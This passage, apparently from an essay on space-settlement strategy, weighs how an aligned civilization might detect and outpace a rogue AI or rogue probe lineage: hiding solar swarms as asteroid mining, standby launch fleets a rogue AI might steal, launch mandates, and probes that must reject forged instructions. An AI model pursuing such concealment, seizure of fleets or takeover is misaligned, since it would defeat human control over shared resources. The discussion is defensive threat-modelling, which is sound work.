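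Detection helps by letting a civilization respond sooner. In the earlier example of a base ten light-years away, a warning ten years earlier could save a quarter of the distant universe. But a warning is useless to a civilization that cannot respond, and it may be hard to get. Stone notes that solar collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and that a builder could pass off the early work as asteroid mining. He gives only a 20% chance that someone could hide a swarm this way, and even then not for long. Detection also gives people more time to reflect, if they trust their detectors.

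Keeping launch capacity ready could shorten the response delay far more. If probes and launchers were already built, the only delay would be the time needed to decide. No probes would have to launch in advance, so in principle people could keep debating what to do with the stars. But the standby fleet is also what a rogue AI or an ambitious general would most want to steal. In the first example, a fleet that cut the forfeited share to zero would save 0.2 percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of takeover from 10% to 10.3%.

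Someone also needs the authority to use the fleet. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an online essay, notes that AIs built for defence may answer to police forces, militaries or companies whose mandates don't include settling space. A defender confined to Earth could lose the distant galaxies even if it won every battle on Earth. Agreeing the mandate in advance would take very few resources and would not commit anyone to a launch.

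Launching first would remove the response delay, but it is also the response most at odds with taking time to reflect, because the probes would carry whatever values their makers had at the time. In the first example, it could save at most 0.2% of the endowment. If haste wasted 1% of what the aligned civilization went on to do with its territory, the loss would be about five times the saving. The calculation changes once somebody detects a rogue probe on its way, because the launch is then certain. With a 40% chance of settling and half the universe at stake, the expected loss is 20%, so launching would be the better choice unless haste spoiled more than about a fifth of the result.

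Launching early conflicts only partly with taking time to reflect, since probes can claim territory long before anyone decides how to use it. MacAskill mentions probes that would build a radio telescope on arrival to receive further instructions. A signal from Earth travels faster than any probe. If a probe left for Andromeda at 99% of light speed, people could think for about 25,000 years and still get instructions there by the time it arrived. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, they would have about 10 million years. For a star 100 light-years away, they would have only about a year, so probes sent to nearby stars would have to wait for instructions after arriving.

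Such a probe would have to hold its territory for ages without using it, obey genuine instructions from home and reject forged ones from a rogue lineage. Forethought's nightwatchmen would have to meet nearly the same requirements. If the aligned civilization can't build probes that meet these requirements, sending them early would risk creating more rogue lineages of its own.
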